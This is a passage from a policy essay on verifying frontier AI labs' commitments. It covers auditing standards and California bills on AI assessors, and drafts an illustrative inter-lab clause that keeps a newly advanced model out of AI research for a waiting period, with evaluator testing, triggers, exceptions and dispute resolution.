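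International bodies have made more progress on ordinary vocabulary. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a set of AI terms in 2022 and a standard for how organisations should manage AI in 2023. European standards committees are writing detailed rules to accompany the AI Act, chiefly for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These standards can help an auditor check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they were not designed to detect whether a new model advances the frontier.

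The auditors need standards too. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills then awaiting the governor's signature. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence. With a list of approved assessors, rival labs would not have to argue about whom to trust. For now they would have to choose an evaluator themselves, as Anthropic did with METR.

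### A clause that a sceptic could check

Anthropic's existing arrangements would support a tighter version of its promise. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three quantities that embedded evaluators would monitor: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The evaluators could use the same records to check whether Anthropic had kept to a waiting period.

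With those records, two labs could agree to the following terms. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Covered model.** The promise covers every model the lab trains, including unfinished versions and versions it never releases.
2. **Test procedure.** An outside evaluator tests each version before the lab's researchers may use it, with a fixed list of tests and the lab's best settings. It also retests the lab's best earlier model in the same way.
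3. **Trigger.** The promise applies if the new version scores at least 2 points above the best model that has already completed a waiting period. If the result is too close to call, the promise applies.
4. **Required action and deadline.** From that moment until 14 days after the lab stops training the model, nobody may use the model or its output in the code, data, designs or experiments for any AI model. If later training adds another 2 points, a new wait begins.
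5. **Exceptions.** The lab may use the model for safety and security projects that the evaluator approved in advance. The results stay out of all other research until the wait ends. The lab may repair an urgent security flaw at once if it tells the evaluator within 24 hours.
6. **Breach.** Any other use is a breach, whatever its purpose. So is a missing record or an untested version.
7. **Disputes.** A panel that neither lab controls decides within seven days, and the wait continues until it does. Each lab may challenge the other once per model.
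8. **Revision.** The labs review the terms every six months. A change needs both labs' consent and applies only to models whose training has not begun.

Suppose the best model that has completed a wait scores 180, and an unfinished version of its successor reaches 183 on 10 January. The lab must keep that version out of its research from that day. If training ends on 31 January, the wait ends on 14 February, 35 days after it began. Under Anthropic's current wording, the lab could argue that it was free to use the unfinished version for the first 21 of those days.

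A sceptical rival would receive the dates, the difference between the two scores, the number of exceptions, and the evaluator's finding on whether there was a breach. It would not have to see code or research plans. It would still have to trust the evaluator, but on much narrower questions than whether Anthropic's research has doubled in speed. Records of which accounts used which model are also easier to judge than a researcher's intentions.

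The tighter terms would require testing every saved version, which takes time and computing power, and getting approval in advance, which could delay urgent safety work. The Trust that helps oversee Anthropic can already approve who reviews the company's risk reports, but a rival has no say in the Trust's decisions. Anthropic would also have to let outsiders settle a dispute about its research schedule, which it has not offered to do.

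The rewritten clause also has several gaps. Safety researchers will remember what the model taught them, and a quarantine on files can't stop them from telling colleagues. A model could become much better at AI research without gaining 2 points on a general index, so the tests would have to give research skills enough weight. A lab could prepare a long queue of experiments during the wait and start them all on the fifteenth day. The evaluator can inspect only the computers it knows about.

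If a lab released its new model to the public during the wait, a competitor outside the pact could use it for capabilities research while the lab itself could not. The labs could apply the same restriction to each other's models, but that wouldn't bind outsiders. They might therefore have to delay public release too, which would make the wait much more expensive.

The labs still have to bargain over the length of the wait. Lab A might want 90 days and Lab B only 14, because they disagree about how much danger each extra day prevents. They could sign for 14 days and include a longer wait that takes effect if an agreed test later gives B reason to worry.
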